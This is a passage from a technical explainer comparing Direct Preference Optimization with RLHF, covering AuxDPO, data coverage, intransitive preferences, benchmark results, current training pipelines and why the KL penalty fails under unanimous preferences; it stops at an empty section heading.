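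It is harder to say how closely a one-parameter policy resembles a language model with billions of parameters. The language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so some misfit is certain. But it usually has many more parameters than the dataset has preference pairs, as Gopalan and colleagues note, and may be able to fit every one. The misfit would then show up mainly on responses outside the dataset.

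### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number, δ, to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset and trains these numbers together with the policy. This gives the loss a way to fit the labels without changing the policy. If the numbers were unrestricted, they could fit all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that would leave the RLHF optimum unchanged if they were added to the true reward.

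In the three-response example, a small increase in θ moves probability from response 2 to response 1 and hardly affects response 3. Adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 therefore does not change which θ is best, and neither does adding any amount to the reward of response 3. At the RLHF value θ = −0.05, with β = 10, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a shared constant. Adding 1.5 to the first two gives the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Every pair now fits exactly at this θ, so it no longer matters how often judges compared each pair.

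Computing the exact set of permitted adjustments is impractical for a large model, so AuxDPO adds a penalty for leaving that set and estimates it separately for each batch. A dataset of n pairs needs 2n extra numbers, which is few compared with the model's parameters.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were RewardBench V2, which contains pairs of better and worse responses, and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained the models either on a separate part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. AuxDPO was more accurate than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, and the gap was often widest after training on UltraFeedback.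 For the smallest model, DPO training on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy on RewardBench V2 by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. IPO, an alternative loss, beat AuxDPO for one model on MMLU-Pro.

The 8-billion-parameter model also had to generate answers to the MMLU-Pro questions:

| Training | Accuracy after UltraFeedback | Accuracy after MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.4% |
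| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

These gains are large but only indirect evidence for the theory, because the experiments did not include an RLHF run and so cannot show that AuxDPO moves a language model towards the RLHF policy. The extra numbers could help simply by absorbing awkward labels that would otherwise distort the policy. Another experiment fits the theory better. When Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last layer of a model, or a small add-on to it, AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO, as expected if the trouble comes from a policy with too little freedom.

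### The comparisons must cover the responses

Even a policy that can represent any distribution over responses can go wrong if the dataset leaves some responses out of its comparisons. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues consider a reference policy that gives three responses equal probability and a dataset that compares only the first two. They wrote the example for the IPO loss, but it also applies to DPO, whose loss likewise depends only on the compared pair.

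Suppose that judges prefer response 1 to response 2 73% of the time, a reward difference of 1, and that β = 1. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever response 1 is e, or about 2.7, times as probable as response 2. This leaves the probability of response 3 undetermined, so infinitely many policies are optimal. Each of them is also the RLHF optimum for some reward of response 3. Setting the other two rewards to 1 and 0 gives, for example:

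| Reward of response 3 | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

Proposition 4 still holds here, but it matches one infinite set of solutions to another, and the two methods can pick solutions that don't correspond. In RLHF, the reward model extrapolates a score for response 3 from its resemblance to other responses, and that score then determines the policy. In DPO, the probability of response 3 is a side effect of the parameter changes made while training on the other two. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) has a similar three-response example, in which one possible DPO solution gives half its probability to a response that the preference data doesn't cover and whose true reward is zero.

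Song and colleagues formalised this contrast by proving how much coverage each method needs. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and measure coverage by the largest value of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). DPO needs this ratio to stay below some constant C for every policy that training might produce. RLHF needs the bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, because its KL penalty keeps it within that range. They also prove that when coverage is incomplete, DPO's policy can end up at an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Their proof assumes bounded rewards, which excludes deterministic preferences.

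DPO's requirement is very hard for language models to meet. If the policy can be any distribution, the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. C must then be at least the number of possible responses, which makes the guarantee useless. RLHF's requirement is weaker but not trivial, because a policy with a modest average divergence from the reference can still have a huge probability ratio on a rare response.

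*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion through a different analysis. It finds that whether DPO converges to the optimal policy depends on which distribution the compared responses came from, which the original derivation does not consider. It also argues that no dataset fixed in advance is likely to cover enough responses for the most capable models.

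Full coverage does not guarantee success either. In the example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so the ratio can never exceed 3, yet DPO still lowers the expected reward. Gopalan and colleagues also question how relevant the proof by Song and colleagues is to actual training, because it shows that a bad policy can have an implicit reward close to the true one, but not that DPO would arrive at that policy.

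### Preferences that no reward can represent

So far the judges have mostly had a consistent reward in mind. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study judges who do not, and give an exact test for them. Take any three responses and add the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. If the preferences come from rewards, the sum is

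(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

The converse is also true. If the sum is zero for every triangle of responses, some reward function reproduces all the preferences exactly.

The 60% cycle fails the test, with a sum of 3 × 0.41, or about 1.2. Preferences with a sensible order can fail it too. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, so each has log-odds of 1. A should then beat C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If A beats C only 73% of the time, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and no reward fits, even though the preferences clearly rank A first, B second and C third.

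As the network grows, the error due to limited capacity shrinks towards zero, but the error due to the triangles remains. For the 60% cycle with equally common pairs, the lowest loss that any reward can reach is 0.693, while a predictor that could treat each pair separately would reach 0.673. Wills and colleagues bound this gap in general using the squared triangle sum, averaged over randomly drawn triples. Their proof that a gap must remain requires preference probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1. The analysis doesn't cover deterministic preferences at all, because their log-odds are infinite.

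Despite the floor on the loss, DPO can still shift probability towards the better response of every pair in the A, B, C example, though by the wrong amount. When the preferences form a cycle, however, it must get at least one pair wrong or treat them all as ties.

RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model has exactly the same difficulty, so these preferences don't separate the two methods. They do make the shared optimum depend on which responses judges happened to compare. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every choice of sampled responses if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. (They assume that each response has some chance of appearing.)

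This happens because, at the optimum, the win rate the policy implies for each response against the sampled opponents must equal its true win rate against them. Changing the mix of opponents therefore changes the win rates the policy has to match. In the A, B, C example, take β = 1 and a reference policy that gives all three responses equal probability. The optimal policy produces A 67% of the time if B appears in nearly every comparison, 57% if all three are sampled equally, and 51% if B hardly ever appears. The judges' opinions are identical in all three cases, and collecting more labels would not remove the differences.

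The dependence becomes more serious when developers train in rounds, using each new policy to write the responses for the next set of comparisons. Chen and colleagues show that a preference cycle can then keep the policy circling indefinitely. Suppose the reference policy stays fixed at equal probabilities for three responses, and all new responses come from the current policy. If the three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next 60% of the time, then by their formula the policy won't settle when β is below about 0.23, a range that includes the usual value of 0.1. Mixing in responses from a fixed source or using a larger β can restore stability.

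It is unclear how often real preferences fail the triangle test. Wills and colleagues leave to future work a practical way of estimating the failure from data. Chen and colleagues built preferences from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses, and found 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 with a strong consistent order. But they chose a rating criterion at random for each pair, which can itself create cycles.

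## How has DPO performed against RLHF, and where is it used now?

DPO did slightly better than PPO in the first experiments, but worse once researchers tuned PPO more carefully. Comparisons since 2025 suggest that the source of the preference pairs matters more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. DPO usually trails reinforcement learning when it uses a fixed dataset, but roughly matches it when the policy generates new pairs during training. Developers of open models now mostly use DPO alongside reinforcement learning.

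### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues ran three tests in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the simplest, GPT-2-large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, covering several methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, which had no reward-model errors. DPO and PPO share an objective, so PPO must have been optimising it poorly.

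The preferences in this test were deterministic, because the more positive continuation always got the preferred label. DPO still achieved high rewards at low divergence, so deterministic labels alone are not enough to make DPO fail.

The second test was summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with ones written by people, and preferred DPO's to the human summary 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token. That was PPO's best setting, and at high temperatures its performance could fall to the level of the base model. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β, so DPO may have had room to improve.

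In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, based on 272 responses and with a margin of error of about six percentage points. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won 54% of the time when the instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not, so which method won depended on the instructions.

The same two policies were then tested on summarising news articles, without further training. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. This was early evidence that DPO can generalise to unfamiliar text, even though it was not trained on the additional Reddit prompts used for PPO.

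The third test, on dialogue, had no strong PPO model to compare with DPO, because the publicly available one tested was no better than an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters. The stand-in for PPO was the response that a reward model scored highest out of 128 sampled for each prompt. DPO did as well as this or better, with a small fraction of the computation per answer.

### A better-tuned PPO

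In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected that PPO's weak results came from poor settings, and made three changes. They normalised the advantages, which measure how much better an outcome was than the critic predicted. They used larger batches than the baseline's 64. They also slowly updated the reference policy as a moving average of the trained policy, instead of freezing it.

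The three changes mattered most for programming. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a supervised model with 34 billion parameters solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. Training with baseline PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Adding the changes one after another raised it to 38.1%, 42.3% and 44.4%. The changes hardly mattered on dialogue, where even baseline PPO scored well above DPO.

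The table compares the tuned PPO with DPO and with iterative DPO, which trains in rounds on newly generated responses. The dialogue and safety results are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the programming results are for Code Llama with 34 billion.

| Test | Supervised only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
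| Safety, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In GPT-4's direct comparisons of the dialogue responses, PPO's won 42% of the time and DPO's won 30%, with the rest ties. On the safety data, DPO made the model safe but less helpful, while PPO improved both safety and helpfulness. On APPS, however, PPO scored slightly below supervised training with a 7-billion-parameter model.

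The programming comparison is not quite fair to DPO. The PPO model was trained on programs it generated itself, with a reward when they passed the tests. On CodeContests, the DPO model was trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and it then wrote meaningless code. The correct program was always the preferred one, so deterministic preferences may have contributed to this failure, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of unfamiliar training text.

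A further experiment on the safety data shows that the source of the responses matters. When the starting model had been fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset, DPO produced a policy that was safe only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on the safe responses in the safety data before DPO raised this to 71.8%. When that model wrote new responses and a reward model labelled them, the rate reached 86.7% after one round of DPO and 99.7% after two. PPO reached at least 99.5% from either starting point. The pattern fits a three-response counterexample in the same paper, in which DPO shifts probability to an answer that the preference data doesn't cover.

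### Fresh pairs from the current policy

In online DPO, the current policy generates several responses to a prompt at each training step, a scorer selects a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on that pair with the usual DPO loss. The scorer can be a reward model, another language model acting as a judge, or an automatic check. Online DPO therefore brings back text generation during training and, usually, a separate model of preferences, both of which the original method removed, but it still needs no critic.

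In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how up to date the model that writes the responses for DPO's preference pairs needs to be. They started every run from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. In semi-online DPO, the model writing the responses was updated to match the trained model every few steps, and in online DPO it was updated at every step. They also ran the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. An answer checker scored answers to maths problems, and a reward model scored replies to ordinary user requests.

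| Training | MATH500 (maths) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain in maths, but only about a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, and each led on some tests. In maths, the pairs could be slightly out of date, as updating the copy every 100 steps gave 58.9, as good as updating it at every step. Less frequent updates make training more efficient because a program can generate the responses for a whole interval in parallel. For chat, however, an interval of 100 steps made training too unstable.

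Online DPO also had problems. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and that changing a constant in the optimiser made this less common. In maths, responses could become very short if the reference policy stayed fixed. All the runs started from the same model, so the exact size of the gaps may differ for other models.

A comparison on a newer model gives a similar ranking. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe version 1.5 of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. They further trained one supervised checkpoint with 8 billion parameters in several ways. IFEval and Multi-IF measure how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

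| Further training | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

The reinforcement-learning stage rewarded the model for passing exactly this kind of check. Online DPO used only a language model's judgement of helpfulness, but scored about the same. The last row suggests that models learn partly different things from the two methods.

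This comparison isolates the effect of fresh data less well than the one by Lanchantin and colleagues, because the offline pairs came from 24 other models and a different judge had scored them. The gap between online and offline DPO was also narrower on a wider range of benchmarks. In an ablation on an intermediate checkpoint, the average rose from 51.4 to 54.0 with offline DPO and to 54.6 with online DPO. On benchmarks held out from development, the average was 49.3 before training, 50.8 after offline DPO and 52.0 after online DPO.

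### Why offline DPO lags

One explanation is that a fixed dataset can't correct mistakes that the policy only starts making during training. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives a simple example, comparing offline DPO with GRPO on a task that requires a strict output format. GRPO kept to the format every time on unfamiliar requests, even without a KL penalty, because any response that broke it immediately received a reward of −1. Offline DPO often broke the format at low β, because a malformed response outside the training pairs never enters its loss.

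Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that this is only part of the explanation. They compared offline and iterative DPO on models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. For iterative DPO, they trained a separate preference model to label the new responses. This model started from the same checkpoint as offline DPO and was trained on the same labelled pairs. Iterative DPO performed better at both sizes, even though it used no new human judgements.

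The separate model estimated preference probabilities more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did, and it more often picked the better of two newly generated responses. Zhang and colleagues then used its estimates in an offline method, DP3O, which trains on both the original label and the estimated probability that one response is better. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. Since DP3O never trains on new responses, better labels must account for a good part of the improvement.

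However, better labels can't explain the results of Lanchantin and colleagues. The same scorer labelled their offline and online pairs, and the offline runs still fell well short of the online ones. Both explanations are probably right, and how much each matters depends on where the offline labels come from.

### What developers use now

In recent open reports, DPO is one of several training stages. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparing an answer with a known solution. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, the model's developers call DPO a "highly iterable, cheap, and stable preference learning method despite its critics". But to make a stronger reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, they used the extra computation for reinforcement learning.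 VentureBeat reported that they continued that stage for another 21 days on 224 processors, and that the model gained more than five points on a mathematics competition and more than four on logic puzzles.

Thomson Reuters used the same order for Thomson, a family of models it built from open Qwen models and described in August 2026. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports two stages of DPO, meant as a warm start for reinforcement learning. The first stage covered a broad mixture of tasks, and the second taught the model to plan research, use search tools and stick to its sources.

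The developers chose offline pairs for the second stage partly because these allow more expensive supervision. A stronger model can write the preferred response using an expert's marking scheme, and the developers can select pairs with a judge that would cost too much to run throughout reinforcement learning. Unlike the standard DPO loss, theirs averages the log-ratio over a response's tokens instead of summing it, and includes a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred response.

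A warm start can hinder later reinforcement learning if it makes a model more reliable but less varied, because there are then fewer good responses to discover and reinforce. To check for this, Chen, Parker and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the model before and after DPO, and calculated the expected best reward among k responses. The DPO model did better at every k they tried, on tasks that neither DPO stage had used. Elsewhere, multilingual scores rose by 9.1% after the first stage, but coding scores fell by 2.9% and writing scores by 3.3%.

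Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, applies DPO after reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model gets only online DPO. In an early test with a 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO shortened the average response from 280 to 160 tokens and made the answers brittle. Xu, Turki and colleagues therefore gave the final 70-billion-parameter model offline DPO first, then online DPO. The two stages together raised its average on the development benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.2% and its AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4. Responses also grew from 253 to 495 tokens, so part of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect a judge's bias toward longer answers.

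The settings were β = 25 for offline DPO and β = 0.1 for online DPO. They differ so much because the offline loss averages the log-ratio over tokens. For two responses of 250 tokens each, β = 25 therefore has the same effect as β = 25/250 = 0.1 in the standard loss. Values of β from different reports are only comparable if the losses treat length in the same way.

DPO replaces reinforcement learning in some projects where generating responses is especially resource-intensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent that researches questions over many steps, so online training would require running long searches throughout the process. Its developers instead generated several attempts at each task in advance, had a language model score them, and paired the two best with the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO.

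The three larger pipelines, however, use both DPO and reinforcement learning. They generally use DPO for qualities that need a judge, such as helpfulness, and rely mostly on reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer. Thomson is a partial exception, because its reinforcement learning also uses many judge-based rewards. Developers of closed models publish too little about their training to show whether they do the same.

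The order of the training stages can also affect how much a model exaggerates majority opinion. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on survey questions, varying the share of answers from each of two demographic groups. Every method exaggerated the majority's share in the models' answers. The exaggeration was greater in sequences that ended in DPO than in those that ended in GRPO, and smallest when supervised fine-tuning was followed by DPO and then GRPO. The researchers suggest that GRPO's training signal fades once most of the sampled answers agree, whereas under DPO the model keeps learning from fixed pairs.

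The theory predicts some exaggeration. If 70% of the labels for a question favour one answer, the Bradley–Terry log-odds are 0.85. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is then lowest at a log-ratio gap of 8.5, which multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by almost 5,000. A policy that began evenly split would end up giving that answer more than 99.9% of the time. The optimal policy of RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model would do the same.

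## Why does the KL penalty fail when one answer always wins?

If judges prefer one answer 70% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest at a finite log-ratio gap, and β determines its size. If they prefer it every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues published this argument in October 2023 as a warning about DPO. In principle, it also applies to RLHF if the reward model fits the preferences perfectly.

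### From a certain preference to an infinite reward

Take a prompt with two responses, and let p be the true probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l. Suppose also that labels are unlimited, so that the observed frequency equals p. The Bradley–Terry model then makes the reward difference equal to the log-odds:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = ln(p/(1−p))

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. The rescaling cancels in a ratio, so the odds between the two responses are

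π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) × (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

As p approaches 1, p/(1−p) goes to infinity, and so does every positive power of it. A larger β makes the exponent smaller but keeps it positive, so the power still goes to infinity. The reference policy's odds don't change this, provided that it gives y_w some probability. In the limit, the optimal policy gives y_l zero probability.

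It may seem strange that a penalty can lose all its force, since the KL divergence has not gone anywhere. The explanation lies in what it costs to move a little more probability from the loser to the winner. Each unit of probability moved earns the reward difference. It also raises the KL charge, and differentiating the divergence shows that this extra charge is βh per unit. The policy stops where the two are equal, at

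βh = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

Because h grows without limit as the loser's probability approaches zero, the marginal KL penalty eventually matches any finite reward difference. A KL-penalised policy with finite rewards therefore keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy could produce. An infinite reward difference always exceeds the marginal penalty, so the policy keeps shifting probability until the loser has none left.

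Switching completely to y_w incurs a finite KL penalty of β ln(1/π_ref(y_w)), which is 6.9 when β = 10 and the reference policy is evenly split between the two answers. A reward difference of 2 is far too small to justify that penalty, but an infinite difference outweighs any finite penalty.

### An accurate prediction and an extreme policy

If everybody really does prefer y_w, an implied preference of 100% is correct, and a reward model that predicted 95% would be wrong. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes a model trained on unanimous labels as overconfident, which is fair if a few judges happened to agree about a response that others would have rejected. But even an accurate prediction of 100% causes trouble when the optimal policy converts it into probabilities for its own responses.

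Suppose two summaries of an article are identical, except that one misspells a name. Every careful judge picks the correct one, so p = 1. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this unanimous preference only as an infinite difference in reward, which is absurd for a mistake that hardly matters. If judges split evenly between a blunt answer and a tactful one, the model gives that pair a reward difference of zero, even if each half cares a great deal. Both results occur because the model treats agreement among judges as strength of preference.

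Losing the summary with the misspelt name may be harmless or even welcome, because few developers would want to keep it. It is more worrying when the losing response was a good answer and only slightly worse than the winner. The reference policy may have given it a high probability for sound reasons, such as variety or fluency, that the comparison did not test. A developer who sets β = 10 wants those reasons to influence the trained policy strongly, but at p = 1 they have no effect.

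### How the penalty weakens as p approaches 1

Azar and colleagues write that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic. The formula for the odds shows how quickly it weakens. The table shows the probability of the winning response under the optimal policy when the reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

| Preference probability p | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
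|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.983 | 0.600 | 0.510 |
| 0.9 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.900 | 0.555 |
| 0.99 | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | 0.990 | 0.613 |
| 0.999 | 1 − 10⁻³⁰ | 0.999 | 0.666 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, the penalty works in every row except the last. A response that loses 999 comparisons in 1,000 keeps a third of the probability, and one that loses all but one in a million would still keep about 20%. To fall to 1%, it would have to win only about once in 10²⁰ comparisons. For any fixed p below 1, raising β can also bring the policy as close to the reference as desired, but it has no effect at p = 1. At p = 0.999, for example, β = 100 gives the winner a probability of only 0.517.

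So a strong KL penalty still has an effect when a preference is only near-deterministic. At β = 10, a true p of 1 requires a policy that always gives the same answer, but a p of 1 − 10⁻²⁰ does not, even though telling the two apart would take something like 10²⁰ comparisons, far more than anyone could collect.

The left-hand column, with the usual β of 0.1, shows almost the opposite. A slim majority of 60% already gives the winner more than 98% of the probability, and by p = 0.9 there is practically nothing left to take from the loser. If the reference policy was evenly split, going from p = 0.9 to p = 1 makes no visible difference to the responses. What changes is the log-ratio gap at which the loss is lowest:

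h = (1/β) × ln(p/(1−p))

At β = 0.1, this is 4 for p = 0.6, 22 for p = 0.9, 46 for p = 0.99, 69 for p = 0.999 and infinite for p = 1.

A gap that large matters when the reference policy strongly favoured the losing response. Two long responses can easily differ by 30 in log-probability, which makes one e³⁰ times as probable as the other. Suppose the reference policy favours the loser by this much and β is 0.1. With p = 0.9, the optimal policy is still about 3,000 times as likely to write the loser as the winner. With p = 0.99, it is about 8 million times as likely to write the winner. With p = 1, it never writes the loser, however strongly the reference policy favoured it.

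Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the log-odds function. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, they show, DPO and RLHF both maximise

average log-odds of beating an opponent − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy's response is compared with an opponent response drawn from a fixed policy. The log-odds that the policy's response is preferred are the difference between the two responses' rewards. Averaged over opponents, these log-odds equal the response's own reward minus a constant, so maximising them gives the same best policy as maximising the reward.

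Written this way, the objective rewards a small gain near certainty as much as a large gain in the middle of the scale. Raising a response's win rate from 0.90 to 0.99 adds ln 99 − ln 9 = ln 11, or 2.4, to its log-odds, the same amount as raising it from 0.50 to 0.917. Going from 0.99 to 0.999, an improvement of less than one percentage point, adds another 2.3, and so does each further nine added to the decimal. Log-odds grow without limit as the win rate approaches 1, so no finite penalty per unit of divergence can offset the possible gain.

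### Training towards a minimum that does not exist

The optimal policy at p = 1 is a limit that no training run reaches. Whether the failure appears in practice depends on how fast the policy approaches that limit.

For a pair with preference probability p, the average DPO loss changes with the gap at a rate of

−β × (p − σ(βh))

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) derives a version of this formula for any number of responses. With p = 0.9, the gradient is zero once the policy implies a preference of 90%. If the gap grows past that point, the gradient changes sign and the next updates shrink it. This correction comes from the training examples in which the usual loser wins. With p = 1 there are no such examples, and the bracket becomes 1 − σ(βh), which shrinks as h grows but stays positive.

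Any classifier trained with the logistic loss behaves like this if it can separate its training data without error. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that on such data the loss has no finite minimiser, so the weights must grow towards infinity to bring the loss to zero.

For two responses, a short calculation gives the entire training path. Let the policy have one adjustable score per response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The gap h is then the change in the difference between the scores since the start of training. Plain gradient descent raises the winner's score at a rate of β σ(−βh) and lowers the loser's at the same rate. In the limit of very small steps,

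dh/dt = 2β σ(−βh)

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Substituting u = βh turns this into

du/dt = 2β² σ(−u) = 2β² / (1 + e^u)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^u and integrating from u = 0 at t = 0 gives

u + e^u = 1 + 2β²t

The right-hand side grows without limit, so u does too, for every positive β. In this equation, β only rescales time. After long training, u is close to ln(2β²t), and the gap is close to ln(2β²t)/β. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but "cannot alter the final destination".

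The slowing can be enormous, however. Here is the winner's probability along the path, again starting from an evenly split reference policy:

| Training time t | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.688 | 0.629 |
| 100 | 0.9996 | 0.995 | 0.729 |
| 10,000 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.810 |
| 1,000,000 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.871 |

With β = 10, the winner would not reach 99% until t was about 4.5 × 10¹⁷. After a realistic training time, the policy would still be moving, and its position would depend on when training stopped. It would also still be fairly close to the reference, which someone might wrongly attribute to the KL penalty. The policy with the smallest β moves slowest at first and fastest later, because β multiplies the early gradient but also appears in the exponential that makes later gradients vanish.

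The same equation shows what early stopping does. With β = 10, the winner's probability passes 0.555 at t = 0.05, 0.613 at t = 0.5 and 0.666 at t = 5. Those are the optimal values for preference probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Training on a deterministic preference therefore passes through the optimal policies for increasingly certain preferences, and each additional nine takes about ten times as long. For this pair, stopping at t = 0.5 gives the same policy as training to convergence on data in which the loser wins one comparison in 100. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit the damage, and it works well here. But it replaces a penalty that has a clear meaning with a stopping time, and the right stopping time depends on β, the learning rate and the optimiser.

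Kruzhilov's stopping-tolerance model gives a similar logarithm. The product βh at the end of training grows only with the logarithm of β, so he calls β a poor control for the final gap. With deterministic labels, β and the learning rate affect where a run stops, but neither creates an optimum at which it should stop.

### More than two responses

When a prompt has several responses, whether a pair with a 100% win rate is a problem depends on the other comparisons. Statisticians settled this question long before language models, because it also arises in sports leagues and taste tests. According to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), an item that wins every comparison against all the others gets an infinite score in the Bradley–Terry model. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, connect these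 infinite scores to the infinite estimates in ordinary logistic regression.

The exact condition for finite scores goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and L. R. Ford Jr. in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states it in terms of a graph with an arrow from each response to every response that it has beaten at least once. The best-fitting scores are finite, and unique up to a shared constant, if and only if a path of arrows leads from every response to every other.

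Suppose A always beats B, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, with all three pairs equally common. B never beats A directly, but B sometimes beats C and C sometimes beats A, so a chain of wins still connects B to A. The fitted rewards put A only 1.15 above B, which implies that A is preferred 76% of the time, when the true figure is 100%. At β = 10, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.33 if the reference policy gives each one third. The KL penalty works normally here despite the deterministic pair, because the other comparisons keep A's fitted reward finite.

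The condition can also fail when every response loses some comparisons. If two good responses each sometimes beat the other, two bad responses do the same, and both good responses always beat both bad ones, then no path of wins leads from the bad pair to the good pair. The best-fitting reward difference between the pairs is infinite, and the optimal policy gives both bad responses zero probability at every β.

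Fisch and colleagues study the case most vulnerable to this failure, in which every response appears in exactly one pair and each pair has one label. No other comparison then limits how far the odds in a pair can move. They prove that if the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately, then for any positive β, the odds of the winner over the loser, relative to the reference, go to infinity in every pair at once.

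They also show that the probability of every losing response must go to zero, while the winners' probabilities only have to stay above zero. Suppose there are three responses, where B always beats A and nobody has compared C with either. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of zero in the limit, and so does one that gives them 0, 0.01 and 0.99. The failure is often described as the winner's probability going to 1, but this is guaranteed only if the winner beats every other possible response, directly or through a chain of comparisons, and no chain leads back to it. When some responses are uncompared, as C is here, the loss requires the loser's probability to go to zero but doesn't determine which responses gain it.

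When some responses are never compared, DPO's solution is not fully determined, even with ordinary preferences. But with p = 0.9, the ratio of B's probability to A's still has a finite best value that depends on β. With p = 1, that ratio has no finite best value, so β no longer determines anything about the optimum.

### The toy experiments

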